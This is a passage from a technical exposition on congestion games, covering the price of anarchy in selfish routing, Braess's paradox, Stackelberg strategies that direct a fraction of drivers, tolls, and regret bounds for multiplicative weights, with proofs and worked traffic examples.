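The agents may leave an approximately stable state after reaching it, but the same bound applies to the expected total number of rounds they spend outside such states. Convergence is this fast only because a few agents are allowed to remain dissatisfied. Suppose 1,000 agents use 500 identical links, with three agents on one link, one on another and two on each of the rest. Only the three can gain by moving, and only if they move to the link with one agent, which they find by sampling that agent. The chance that any of them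 does so in a given round is about 0.3%, so satisfying everyone takes time proportional to the number of agents.

Approximate stability compares agents only with each other, so an approximately stable state can be far from an equilibrium. If all thousand commuters from the first example start on the same road, each takes 100 minutes, which is also the average. A driver alone on the other road would take about 20 minutes, but nobody ever switches because there is nobody on that road to copy.

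A route can also disappear during play if all its users happen to leave in the same round. Ackermann, Fischer and colleagues showed that this is very unlikely in large populations when each agent chooses one link, an empty link has no delay and the agents start on random links. If each link's delay is also proportional to its number of users, and an ideal split would put enough agents on every link, the average delay ends up at most about three times the optimum.

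Agents can rediscover lost routes by sometimes sampling a route directly instead of sampling another agent. Under imitation, a road with few users attracts few newcomers at a time, but if a thousand drivers each pick one of two roads at random, about 500 will consider an empty road in the same round. This exploration therefore requires stronger damping, which makes it slow on its own. If agents choose at random between imitation and exploration in each round, they eventually reach a Nash equilibrium and take only about twice as long as pure imitators to become approximately stable.

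### Low social cost before play settles

Agents can reach a good collective outcome long before they stop switching strategies. Awerbuch, Azar and colleagues (2008) proved this in *Fast Convergence to Nearly Optimal Solutions in Potential Games* for congestion games with bounded jumps, including asymmetric ones in which even an approximate equilibrium may take exponentially many steps to reach. For linear costs, the agents reach a social cost close to 2.5 times the optimum after polynomially many steps, which is about what the price-of-anarchy bound guarantees at a pure equilibrium.

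Their proof relates the social cost to the savings still available. Let Δ be the sum of what each agent could save by switching alone while the others stay put. When costs are linear,

social cost ≤ 2.5 × optimum + 2Δ.

At an equilibrium, Δ is zero, so the social cost is at most 2.5 times the optimum, the usual bound. Away from equilibrium, a high social cost means that agents can save a lot by moving. For example, if the social cost is more than 2.8 times the optimum, Δ must be more than 5% of the social cost. With 100 agents, at least one can then save more than 0.05% of the social cost. The potential is never larger than the social cost, so if the agent with the most to gain moves next, the potential falls by more than 0.05%. Even if the potential starts at 1,000 times its minimum, fewer than 14,000 such moves can occur.

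The agents may later return to states whose social cost is more than 2.8 times the optimum, but those visits count towards the same 14,000. Once the social cost has been below 2.8 times the optimum, the potential is below that level too, and it never rises afterwards. With linear costs, the social cost is at most twice the potential, so it stays below 5.6 times the optimum from then on.

If the agents move in an arbitrary order, the theorem requires them to ignore small savings, as in Chien and Sinclair's analysis, and to get regular chances to move. The first requirement is essential. Awerbuch and colleagues constructed a game with linear costs in which agents get regular turns but pursue every gain, and the social cost can still be far above the optimum after exponentially many best responses. The ratio of social cost to the optimum grows at least in proportion to √n/log n, where n is the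 number of agents. In this game, many high-cost agents each have a much lower-cost alternative, but whenever one of them gets a turn, a roving group of about √n others has just crowded onto that alternative, so the agent stays where it is.

Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta proved in 2005 that if congestion-game agents instead play best responses in random order, the expected time to reach a social cost within a constant factor of the optimum is polynomial. Their result also covers games with agents of different sizes, which may have no pure equilibrium. To describe where play ends up in such games, they introduced the sink equilibrium, a set of states in which best responses by one agent at a time can lead from any state to any other, but never out of the set.

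A pure equilibrium is a sink with one state. In rock-paper-scissors with alternating moves, the six states in which the players show different hands form a sink, because the loser always switches to the hand that beats the winner's. Milchtaich's six-step cycle is not a sink, because the group would leave it if a different agent moved second. Agents who move in random order eventually enter some sink and never leave it, so the average social cost of the states they visit there can measure the outcome even if they keep switching forever.

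## How much selfish routing can cost

Even when drivers settle on their routes, they may spend more time on the road than they need to. The classic results on how much extra time they spend are about nonatomic games, where each driver has a negligible effect on traffic. Such a game is at equilibrium when no driver could reach their destination faster by another route. All of its equilibria have the same social cost.

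### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest example in 1920. Drivers choose between two roads. The first always takes one hour, and the second takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower than the first, and it is faster as long as anyone stays on the first, so at equilibrium everyone takes the second road and spends an hour on it.

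If the drivers split evenly, half spend an hour and half spend 30 minutes, an average of 3/4 of an hour. This is the best possible split, because the average, (1 − x) + x², is lowest at x = ½. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. Nobody is worse off under the even split than at equilibrium, but it can't last, because anyone on the first road could save time by switching.

The loss arises because drivers ignore the delay they cause others. One more driver on the second road spends x hours there and also adds x hours to the other drivers' combined travel time. This total of 2x hours exceeds the one hour the driver would spend on the first road once more than half the drivers are on the second. A toll worth x hours would make drivers take this delay into account and split evenly. But those on the second road would then spend half an hour driving and pay a toll worth another half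 hour, so nobody would gain unless the drivers got the money back. An authority could instead direct some of the traffic, as the next section explains.

### Braess's paradox

In 1968 Dietrich Braess found a network in which adding a road makes everyone's trip longer. Suppose two routes lead from one town to another. Each consists of a wide road that always takes an hour and a narrow road that takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. Drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 1 + ½ = 1.5 hours.

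Now the authorities link the end of the first narrow road to the start of the second with a connector that takes no time to cross. Drivers can use both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. A narrow road never takes more than an hour, so this route is never slower than the old ones, and everyone ends up on it. Each narrow road then takes an hour, and every trip takes 2 hours. Going back to an old route would also take 2 hours, so no driver gains by switching. The best possible average is still 1.5 hours, so the price of anarchy is again 4/3.

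*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) describes Cohen and Horowitz's mechanical version of Braess's paradox, in which a weight hangs from a network of springs and strings. The springs lengthen under load, just as travel time on a narrow road increases with traffic, and the strings correspond to roads with fixed travel times. Cutting a particular taut string makes the weight rise.

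### The 4/3 bound

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost never exceeds 4/3 in a nonatomic network with affine costs, however many roads, origins and destinations it has. Every equilibrium of a nonatomic game minimises the potential, which gives a weaker bound of 2. *A geometric approach to the price of anarchy in nonatomic congestion games* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2008) gives a short proof of the 4/3 bound.

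Let f_e be the traffic on road e at equilibrium, and let g_e be the traffic on it under some other routing of the same trips. If c_e(x) is the travel time on road e when it carries traffic x, the total travel times of the two routings are C(f) = Σ c_e(f_e) f_e and C(g) = Σ c_e(g_e) g_e.

Imagine that every road's travel time stays frozen at its equilibrium value. All drivers are already on their fastest routes at those times, so no rerouting can lower the total:

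Σ c_e(f_e) f_e ≤ Σ c_e(f_e) g_e

This is the variational inequality for equilibrium flows. Its right-hand side isn't quite C(g), because it combines the traffic of one routing with the travel times of the other. On each road, the difference is

[c_e(f_e) − c_e(g_e)] g_e.

If the cost is ax + b, this equals a(f_e − g_e)g_e. It is zero or negative when g_e is at least f_e. Otherwise f_e − g_e and g_e are two non-negative numbers that add up to f_e, so their product is at most f_e²/4. The difference is therefore at most a quarter of af_e², and so at most a quarter of the road's total travel time at equilibrium, c_e(f_e) f_e. Adding up all the roads gives

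C(f) ≤ C(g) + ¼ C(f),

and hence C(f) ≤ (4/3) C(g). Taking g to be the optimal routing proves the theorem.

The proof can hold travel times fixed only because each driver has a negligible effect on them. In an atomic game, a driver who switches also slows the new road, so equilibrium is a weaker condition and the ratio can reach 5/2.

The theorem also limits Braess's paradox. Any routing that avoids a closed road is still possible when the road is open, so with affine costs, closing roads can't cut the total travel time at equilibrium by more than a quarter. Roughgarden (2007), in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, explains that leaving every road open keeps travel time within a factor of 4/3 of the best achievable by closures, and that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP. With steeper costs, closing k roads can divide travel time by as much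 as k + 1 when all drivers share an origin and a destination.

### Steeper costs and the shape of the network

Suppose Pigou's second road takes x^p hours instead of x. Everyone still uses it at equilibrium and spends an hour. The best plan puts a fraction (p + 1)^(−1/p) of the drivers on it, and the price of anarchy is

1 / (1 − p(p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p)).

| p | Share on the second road in the best plan | Average trip in the best plan (hours) | Price of anarchy |
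|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.750 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 58% | 0.615 | 1.626 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.528 | 1.896 |
| 4 | 67% | 0.465 | 2.151 |

The ratio is about 3.5 for p = 10 and 18 for p = 100, and for large p it grows in proportion to p/ln p. When p is large, the second road stays fast until it is almost full, so moving a few drivers to the first road saves the others nearly all of their travel time. Transport engineers often use p = 4, following a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads.

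The same ratios are the worst possible in any nonatomic network whose costs are polynomials of degree at most p with no negative coefficients. The proof of the 4/3 bound still works with the quarter replaced by the largest fraction that such costs allow. For x^p, that fraction is p(p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p), the number subtracted in the formula.

The proof uses the network's layout only in the variational inequality, which holds for every layout, and then treats each road separately. The largest possible difference on one road equals the loss in a two-road network where the other road's travel time is fixed at the first road's equilibrium travel time. Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, therefore concludes that, under mild conditions, for any class of travel-time functions that includes constants, two parallel roads are enough to produce the worst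 ratio possible in any network. Allowing only simple networks doesn't improve the bound.

This result describes the worst network in a class, but a particular city's ratio still depends on its layout. The result also depends on the class of costs. If every road's delay is proportional to its traffic, with no fixed part, selfish routing is optimal in every network.

### Selfish traffic and twice as much optimal traffic

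No finite ratio covers all cost functions, since p can be arbitrarily large. But Roughgarden and Tardos proved that, as long as costs are continuous and never fall as traffic grows, the total travel time of selfish traffic is at most that of twice as much traffic routed optimally. This is called a bicriteria bound because it compares both travel time and the amount of traffic.

The frozen travel times give a short proof. Let h be any routing of twice as much traffic between each origin and destination. At the frozen times, none of its trips can be faster than the equilibrium trip between the same places, so

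Σ c_e(f_e) h_e ≥ 2C(f).

If h puts at least as much traffic on a road as f does, the road's term in this sum is at most c_e(h_e) h_e, because more traffic never makes a road faster. If h puts less traffic on it, the term is at most c_e(f_e) f_e. Either way, the term is at most the sum of these two bounds. Adding over all roads gives 2C(f) ≤ C(h) + C(f), so C(f) ≤ C(h).

For affine costs, Correa and colleagues showed that the comparison needs only 25% more traffic instead of twice as much.

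Engineers often model the delay on a data network link as 1/(u − x), where u is the link's capacity and x is its traffic. For such links, the bound implies that selfish routing with every capacity doubled works at least as well as optimal routing with the original capacities. Spare capacity also limits the price of anarchy. By Roughgarden's formula for these delays, the ratio is at most about 2.08 if the total traffic is at most 90% of the smallest link's capacity, and about 1.21 if it is at most half.

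### Estimates for real cities

Estimates for actual road networks are mostly well below the worst case, but they vary widely with the data and the method.

In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007) calculated equilibrium and optimal flows on maps of the main roads in Boston, London and New York. They assumed that delays grow with the tenth power of traffic, for which the worst possible ratio of equilibrium to optimal travel time is about 3.5. The highest ratios they reported were 1.30 for trips from Harvard Square to Boston Common, 1.24 for a pair of places in London and 1.28 for a pair in New York. They also found Braess's paradox, where closing a single road shortens the average trip at equilibrium. This was true of 6 of Boston's 246 road segments, 7 in London and 12 in New York. Each calculation used hypothetical traffic, with every car travelling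 between the same two places.

*When is selfish routing bad?* (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues, 2017) used a standard model of Sioux Falls with 528 pairs of origins and destinations. At the median traffic level of about 360,000 trips an hour, the ratio was only 1.005. It was exactly 1 below about 37,000 trips an hour, rose above 1 at intermediate levels and then fell back towards 1.

Pigou's roads show the same pattern. With half as many drivers or fewer, selfish drivers all take the second road, which is also the best outcome, so the ratio is 1. With the original number it is 4/3. With ten times as many, nine tenths take the first road even at equilibrium, and the ratio is 10/9.75, or about 1.03. The ratio peaks at the original number of drivers, when the first road becomes as fast as the second. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) proves that with affine costs, the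 highest ratio always occurs at a traffic level where the set of fastest routes changes.

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues proved that if traffic between all pairs of places grows in proportion, the ratio approaches 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic on any network with polynomial costs. With other costs it need not, even if they are smooth and convex. In their counterexample, which has three parallel roads with such costs, the ratio stays a fixed distance above 1 at every traffic level.

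Recorded trips provide a more direct check. Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *Routing Games in the Wild*, analysed the morning trips of 15,875 students in Singapore, who carried sensors that logged their location every 13 seconds for up to four days. They divided the recorded travel times by Google's estimates for the same trips without traffic or waiting. No routing plan could make the trips faster than they would be on empty roads, so the result, 1.34, is an upper bound on the price of anarchy for these trips.

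That average combines public transport, at 1.18, with cars, at 1.86. The car figure is below the fourth-power worst case of 2.151, but it is high enough that selfish routing could still cause a substantial loss. It is also sensitive to the estimates of empty-road times: Monnot, Benita and Piliouras's earlier analysis, *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017), put the upper bound at 1.22 overall and 1.94 for cars.

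In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016) used traffic data from eastern Massachusetts to infer where people were travelling and how delays grew with traffic. Their estimates of the price of anarchy averaged about 1.5, according to Monnot and colleagues, far above the figure for Sioux Falls.

Real ratios tend to be below the worst case partly because real roads take time to travel even when empty, unlike Pigou's second road. Correa and colleagues proved that if congestion at most doubles the travel time on every road, the fourth-power bound falls from 2.151 to 1.365. They cite a 2005 report in which rush-hour trips took on average 1.48 times as long as free-flowing ones in very large US urban areas, and 1.75 times as long in Los Angeles, the most congested city. These are city averages, though, and the theorem needs the condition to hold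 on each road.

Drivers also ignore very long routes. Benita, Bilò and colleagues (2020) found in *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* that close to 80% of commuters in the Singapore data used routes that would take at most twice as long as the shortest one on empty roads. If drivers consider only such routes, the fourth-power bound is 1.70 in general and 1.37 when the routes share no intersections. So the shape of the network does affect the bound once a model excludes routes as unequal as Pigou's.

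### What the ratio leaves out

The plan with the lowest total travel time can leave some drivers worse off than they are at equilibrium. Suppose Pigou's first road took 72 minutes instead of 60. Selfish drivers would still all take the second road and spend an hour each. The plan with the lowest total would send 40% of them along the first road, so that the rest need only 36 minutes. The average would fall to 50.4 minutes, but the drivers on the first road would each spend 12 minutes more than at equilibrium.

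*Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) calculates the ratio under different assumptions about how far one can compare delays across groups of travellers. It uses a simplified map of Zurich with 525 road segments and 14,178 simulated trips. Both the ratio without tolls and the toll at which inefficiency peaked depended on the assumption. A planner therefore has to decide how to compare people's delays before using the ratio to choose a toll.

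Traffic can also be terrible when the ratio is low. In the first example of the thousand commuters, each of two identical roads takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes for every thousand users. If 10,000 commuters split evenly between them, each trip takes seven hours. That split is both the equilibrium and the optimum, so the price of anarchy is exactly 1. Trips are slow because there is too little road space, which better routing can't fix.

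Finally, real traffic may not be at equilibrium. About 94% of the Singapore students who used the same means of transport every day also took the same route. Monnot and colleagues compared students who lived in the same neighbourhood, left within the same 20 minutes and travelled to the same school by the same means. Those who weren't the fastest in their group took on average 6 minutes longer than the fastest, and the average trip lasted about 29 minutes. So many students may have kept to a route that wasn't the quickest, some perhaps because they preferred a cheaper or more comfortable trip.

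In other cases, traffic may never settle. *The route to chaos in routing games*, by Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, studies drivers who learn by multiplicative weights, a rule that shifts probability towards routes that have done well. It shows that as demand rises, these drivers can start to oscillate between routes and then behave chaotically, with large losses. Heavy traffic can therefore bring the price of anarchy close to 1 while keeping drivers from reaching the equilibrium whose cost it measures.

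## How far directing a fraction of the agents helps

An authority that can't choose every driver's route may still control some of the traffic, such as a fleet of vans or cars routed by a central planner. Game theorists model this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits first and followers respond. The leader chooses routes for a fraction α of the drivers, and the rest settle into an equilibrium given those routes. The price of anarchy still compares the total cost of all drivers, directed or not, with the optimum.

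In Pigou's example, drivers choose between two roads. The first always takes an hour, and the second takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. Selfish drivers all take the second road, so every trip takes an hour. If a leader sends 25% of the drivers to the first road, the others all take the second and spend 0.75 hours each, so the average trip falls to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.8125 hours. If the leader sends half the drivers to the first road, the average is 0.75 hours, which is the optimum.

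The followers, who choose their own routes, get all of the benefit. When the leader directs half the traffic, the followers spend 30 minutes on the road, while the directed drivers still spend an hour. Any directed driver could save about half an hour by disobeying, so the leader must be able to enforce the routes it assigns.

*Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair* (2025) proposes rotating compliant automated cars among routes so that they share the slow trips evenly. If a leader directed everyone on Pigou's roads, each driver could take the slow road every other day and average 45 minutes. A leader who directed three quarters of the drivers would need to send two thirds of that group on the slow road each day, so the directed drivers would average 50 minutes and the followers 30. A leader who directed half the drivers would need to send all of them on the slow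 road every day, so the leader couldn't rotate them.

### Filling the slowest routes first

Directing drivers to a route that followers would fill anyway achieves nothing. On Pigou's roads, if the leader sent its 25% to the second road, every trip would still take an hour. The largest-latency-first strategy avoids this waste. The leader computes the optimal plan for all traffic, then fills the routes in that plan from slowest to fastest until it runs out of drivers. This leaves the fast routes to the followers, who are willing to use them.

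Roughgarden proved that on parallel links, where each driver chooses one of several roads between the same two places, this strategy keeps the price of anarchy to at most 1/α for any continuous costs that never fall as traffic increases. Without a leader, no finite bound covers all such costs. Swamy gives a short proof of the 1/α bound in *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games*.

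Let the total traffic be 1, and let T be the travel time, in the optimal plan, of the fastest link the leader uses. All directed drivers are on links that take at least T in that plan, so the optimal cost is at least αT. The followers' trips can't take longer than T. If they did, every link the leader hadn't filled would take longer than T and so would carry more traffic than in the optimal plan. The filled links would carry at least as much as in the plan, so the total traffic would exceed 1. The followers' combined cost is therefore at most (1 − α)T, which is at most (1 − α)/α times the optimum. The directed drivers' combined cost is at most the optimum, because followers never make the leader's links slower than they are in the optimal plan. Adding the two bounds shows that the total cost is at most 1/α times the optimum.

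No strategy can guarantee less. Suppose Pigou's second road takes no time while it carries up to 74% of the drivers, but its travel time then climbs steeply and reaches an hour at 75%. The best plan sends 26% to the first road, which always takes an hour, for an average of 0.26 hours. A leader with 25% of the drivers can't prevent the other 75% from taking the second road, so everyone spends an hour, almost four times the optimum. With 26% of the drivers, the leader could achieve the optimum.

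Less extreme costs allow better guarantees. For a class of costs whose price of anarchy is ρ without a leader, Swamy proved that largest-latency-first reduces it to at most α + (1 − α)ρ on parallel links. For fourth-power costs, directing 25% of the agents gives a bound of about 1.86, compared with 2.15 without direction. For affine costs, Roughgarden proved a bound of 4/(3 + α), which is the best possible.

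Largest-latency-first isn't always the best strategy for a particular network. Roughgarden showed that finding the best one is NP-hard, even on parallel links with affine latencies. Kumar and Marathe later found a polynomial-time method for parallel links that comes as close to the best strategy as desired.

### How much control is enough

Directing a few drivers may change nothing. Suppose Pigou's second road takes 80x minutes instead of 60x. Selfish drivers then put 75% of the traffic on it and 25% on the first road, and every trip takes an hour. If a leader sends 25% of the drivers to the first road, the followers all take the second, and traffic splits as before. In general, a leader who puts no more traffic on any route than selfish drivers would has no effect, because the followers make up the difference. To shorten the average trip here, the leader must direct more than 25% of the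 drivers. In 2007, Sharma and Williamson derived a formula for this threshold on parallel links with affine costs.

Restoring the optimum requires the leader to direct a larger fraction of the drivers. A follower will keep to the optimal plan only if their route is as fast as any other at the plan's travel times, so the leader has to supply all the traffic on slower routes. With the 80x road, the optimal plan puts 62.5% of the drivers on the first road, where they spend an hour, and the rest on the second, where they spend half an hour. The leader therefore needs to direct 62.5% of the drivers. Kaporis and Spirakis showed how to compute this minimum fraction efficiently in any network with one origin and one destination, but finding the best strategy when the leader directs fewer drivers is hard.

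In some networks, the leader can reach the optimum only by directing every driver. In Braess's network with the connector, the optimal plan splits drivers evenly between the two original routes, which then take 90 minutes each. The route over the connector would take only 60, so no follower would keep to the plan. If the leader directs half the drivers and splits them evenly between the original routes, the followers all use the connector. Their trips take 90 minutes, the directed drivers' trips take 105, and the average is about 8% above the optimum. Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer (2010) proved in *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* that a leader directing half the drivers cannot do better in this network.

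### Networks beyond parallel links

Swamy proved that largest-latency-first keeps the price of anarchy at or below 1 + 1/α in series-parallel networks, for any latency functions. These networks are built from single roads by repeatedly joining networks end to end or side by side. At least one of the optimal routes left for the followers always has no more traffic on any of its roads than in the optimal plan. That route is no slower than planned, which limits how long the followers' trips can take. In Braess's network, which isn't series-parallel, followers can combine the congested parts of two optimal routes and overload both.

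If costs are affine, a bound holds for every network, even with many origins and destinations. It uses a simpler strategy called SCALE, in which the leader puts a fraction α of the optimal traffic on each route. Karakostas and Kolliopoulos proved that the price of anarchy is then at most

(1 + s)² / (1 + 2s), where s = √(1 − α).

| Directed fraction | Best guarantee on parallel links | SCALE in any network |
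|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 25% | 1.231 | 1.275 |
| 50% | 1.143 | 1.207 |
| 75% | 1.067 | 1.125 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Bonifaci and colleagues found a shorter proof, which extends the argument for the 4/3 bound. Take α = ¾, and let f_e be the total traffic on road e and o_e its traffic in the optimal plan. If travel times stayed frozen at their current values, the followers couldn't gain by switching to the quarter of the optimal plan that the leader left out. Hence

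C(f) ≤ Σ c_e(f_e) o_e.

Each term on the right is at most ¾ c_e(o_e) o_e + ⅓ c_e(f_e) f_e. If f_e is less than o_e, three quarters of the term is at most the first part of this bound, because the road is no slower with f_e than with o_e. The remaining quarter is at most the second part, because the leader alone supplies ¾ of o_e, so f_e is at least ¾ o_e. If f_e is at least o_e, let t = o_e/f_e. When traffic falls, an affine cost falls at most in proportion, so the bound holds if t − ¾t² is at most ⅓. This is true because the maximum of t − ¾t² is ⅓, reached at t = ⅔. Summing over the roads gives C(f) ≤ ¾ C(o) + ⅓ C(f), and hence C(f) ≤ 1.125 C(o).

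For arbitrary costs, Bonifaci and colleagues proved that no bound that depends only on α holds in every network. Their construction is easiest to follow when half the drivers are directed. A quarter of all drivers make a long trip through k bottlenecks in a row. The rest are local drivers, split into k equal groups, one at each bottleneck, who can either go through their bottleneck or take a detour that always lasts an hour. A bottleneck takes no time to pass when only long-distance drivers use it, and y hours when a fraction y of its local group joins them.

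If all the local drivers took their detours, the average trip would last 45 minutes. But undirected local drivers never take the detour, because passing the bottleneck takes less than an hour unless the whole group uses it. Even if the leader uses all its drivers to keep local traffic off the bottlenecks, it controls only two thirds of that traffic, and the remaining third adds an average of 20 minutes at every bottleneck. With 90 bottlenecks, the long trip takes 30 hours, and the average over all drivers is about 8 hours, more than ten times the optimum. For any directed fraction below 100%, this ratio grows without limit as k increases.

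Bonifaci and colleagues obtained the same result for drivers who all share one origin and one destination, but it requires ever larger networks. They also proved that, in this setting, largest-latency-first keeps the ratio at or below (n − 1)(m + 1/α) in a network with n junctions and m roads. In Braess's network with half the drivers directed, that bound is 21, so it is useful mainly as proof that small networks can't have unlimited losses.

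The construction works whatever the other half of the drivers do, even if they choose their routes out of pure altruism. Bonifaci and colleagues contrast this with a result of Chen and Kempe, who gave every driver the same degree of concern for others. If each driver's objective puts a weight β on the average delay of all drivers and the rest on their own delay, the price of anarchy is at most 1/β in any network, under a convexity condition on costs. Giving every driver a little concern for others can therefore provide a stronger guarantee than completely controlling most of the drivers.

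Directing some of the traffic also reduces the extra capacity a network needs to offset selfish routing. For data links with capacity u, traffic x and delay 1/(u − x), doubling every capacity is enough when no traffic is directed. Bonifaci and colleagues showed that when a leader directs a fraction α of the traffic using the SCALE strategy, multiplying every capacity by 1 + √(1 − α) is enough. If the leader directs three quarters of the traffic, for example, the network needs at most 50% more capacity.

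### When each agent counts

Selfish agents can do more damage in atomic games, where the price of anarchy with affine costs can reach 5/2. In *Stackelberg Strategies for Atomic Congestion Games*, Fotakis studied how much directing some of the agents reduces this ratio, considering only pure equilibria. When half the agents are directed using the largest-latency-first strategy, the worst-case ratio is between 1.67 and 1.81. The 1/α bound for arbitrary costs still holds on parallel links.

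Fotakis also found a strategy that needs far fewer directed agents when the population is large compared with the number of resources. The leader places at least λ agents on each resource, or as many as the optimal plan puts there if that is fewer. For affine costs, the price of anarchy is then at most (4λ − 1)/(3λ − 1). With 1,000 agents and 100 resources, directing 100 agents, one per resource, guarantees a price of anarchy of at most 1.5, compared with a bound of about 2.36 for largest-latency-first.

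An agent can be deterred from switching to an almost empty resource because its own arrival would raise the cost there, even when the switch would help the group. This strategy, called Cover, reduces that effect by placing several directed agents on the resource, so that one more raises the cost by a smaller proportion. As λ grows, the bound approaches 4/3, the bound for nonatomic games.

### Followers who are still learning

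All these bounds assume that the followers have reached an equilibrium. If the leader keeps its routes fixed, the followers play an ordinary congestion game in which each road already carries some traffic. Followers who improve one at a time must therefore eventually reach a pure equilibrium, though this may take very long. If the leader keeps changing its routes in response, this argument fails because costs change between the followers' moves. A leader may also exploit the way followers learn, as in the auctions discussed later.

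Early results can overstate the benefit of directing agents. In the earlier example with the road that takes 80x minutes, suppose the leader takes control of a random 25% of the drivers and sends them all to the slow road. On the first day, traffic on the faster road falls from 75% to about 56% of drivers, and the trip there drops to 45 minutes. The average trip across both roads takes about 52 minutes instead of 60, so a trial that ended that day would show a saving of 14%. But the followers still on the slow road gain by moving, and once enough of them have moved, every trip takes an hour again.

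*Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025) distinguishes Stackelberg routing, where a fleet predicts the equilibrium its routes will produce, from myopic routing, where it plans day by day. A myopic fleet does not need to predict which routes human drivers will eventually settle on, but it still needs precise predictions of their traffic.

### Automated cars among human drivers

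Automated cars are an obvious candidate for the directed fraction. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) adapts SCALE to them. On every road, the leader puts a fraction α of that road's optimal traffic, counting human-driven and automated cars together. If travel times are affine in traffic and both kinds of car affect them equally, the earlier table applies, so directing a quarter of the cars lowers the guaranteed ratio by only about 4%.

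Automated cars may affect congestion differently from human-driven cars, for example because they can drive closer together. The paper measures this difference with a quantity that equals 1 when the two kinds are interchangeable. Even when all traffic is selfish, the paper's starting bound applies only if this quantity is above ¼.

The guarantees also assume that the leader wants to reduce everyone's travel time, whereas a fleet operator may care only about its own customers. On Pigou's original roads, an operator with half the cars minimises its customers' average travel time by sending half of them to each road. Its customers then average 52.5 minutes, and the other drivers take 45. The average over all drivers is 48.75 minutes, the same as a leader trying to minimise everyone's travel time achieves with a quarter of the cars. Bonifaci and colleagues point out that in the bottleneck network,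 the total travel time of the leader's own drivers can be arbitrarily many times the optimal total for the whole network.

### Tolls

Tolls influence drivers without taking away any choice. In Braess's network, a toll on the connector worth 30 minutes of a driver's time makes the route through it cost as much as the original routes when traffic is split optimally. Drivers then keep to the original routes, so nobody pays the toll. Without tolls, a leader would have to direct every driver to get the same result.

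In nonatomic games, tolls can make the optimal plan an equilibrium in any network, even if drivers value their time differently. Choosing the tolls has the same leader-follower structure. *Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games* (2026) has the leader set tolls, prices or link capacities, and evaluates them by the resulting equilibrium. But tolls require a payment system, and some drivers may have to pay a lot. Directing part of the traffic requires neither money nor communication with the followers.

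A leader can also combine directing traffic with tolls. Swamy showed that a leader who uses largest-latency-first and then adds tolls can enforce the optimum while charging no driver more than 1/α times the average optimal trip time. If the leader directs no traffic, the tolls on a route may have no such limit. Swamy reports that Caragiannis and colleagues found that when each agent controls a non-negligible amount of traffic and can't split it, tolls that restore the optimum may not exist, even on parallel links with linear latencies.

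## How low regret leads to coarse correlated equilibrium

The bounds on selfish routing, with or without a leader, apply only once drivers have reached an equilibrium. Low regret is an easier requirement, because each agent can meet it whatever the others do.

Suppose a driver chooses between two roads on four days, with these travel times in minutes.

| Day | Road A | Road B | Driver's choice | Driver's time |
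|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | A | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | B | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | A | 30 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | B | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 120 | | 140 |

The best single road was A, at 100 minutes, so the driver's regret is 40 minutes, or 10 a day. In general, if action a costs c_t(a) in round t and the agent chooses it with probability p_t(a), then

Regret(T) = Σ_t Σ_a p_t(a) c_t(a) − min_a Σ_t c_t(a).

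Regret can be negative because the benchmark is a single action used in every round. A driver who had guessed right every day would have spent 80 minutes and had a regret of −20. The formula also holds the other agents' choices fixed, although they might have reacted if the driver had used road A every day.

### Multiplicative weights

Multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge, is the standard rule with low regret. With costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it works as follows:

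1. Give each of the d actions a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose an action with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Look up what every action cost in that round, including those not chosen, and multiply each action's weight by e^(−η × cost).

The number η is the step size. To bound the regret, let C be the agent's expected total cost after T rounds and C* the total cost of the best single action. The best action's weight ends at e^(−ηC*), so the total weight is at least that much. The total starts at d, and each round multiplies it by the average of e^(−η × cost) under the agent's current probabilities. By a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, this average is at most e^(−η × expected cost + η²/8). The final total is therefore at most d · e^(−ηC + η²T/8). Comparing the two bounds and taking logarithms gives

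C − C* ≤ (ln d)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is large when the step is small, because the agent is slow to abandon bad actions, and the second is large when the step is large, because the agent overreacts to the latest costs. The bound is smallest at η = √(8 ln d / T), which gives a regret of at most √(T ln d / 2). With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the step size is about 0.043 and the bound is about 107, or 0.011 per round. With a million rounds and a newly tuned step, the bound falls to about 0.001 per round. The proof assumes nothing about where the costs come from, so the bound holds however the other agents behave.

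If the step size stays fixed as T grows, the bound on average regret falls only to η/8, and actual regret can stay near that level. Suppose two actions take turns costing 1, while the other costs 0. After each odd round, the agent shifts probability towards the action that cost 0, which will cost 1 in the next round. That round restores equal weights, and the pattern repeats. With η = 0.1, the agent keeps losing about 0.0125 more per round than either fixed action. An agent that doesn't know T in advance can avoid this by shrinking its step size in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the current round. Its total regret is then of order √T.

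No rule can guarantee much lower regret against arbitrary costs. Suppose a fair coin decides in each round which of two actions costs 1 and which costs 0. Over 10,000 rounds, every rule has an average total cost of 5,000. The action that turns out better has an average total cost of about 4,960, because of luck, so the expected regret is about 40. The bound for multiplicative weights with two actions is 59.

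### From regret to equilibrium

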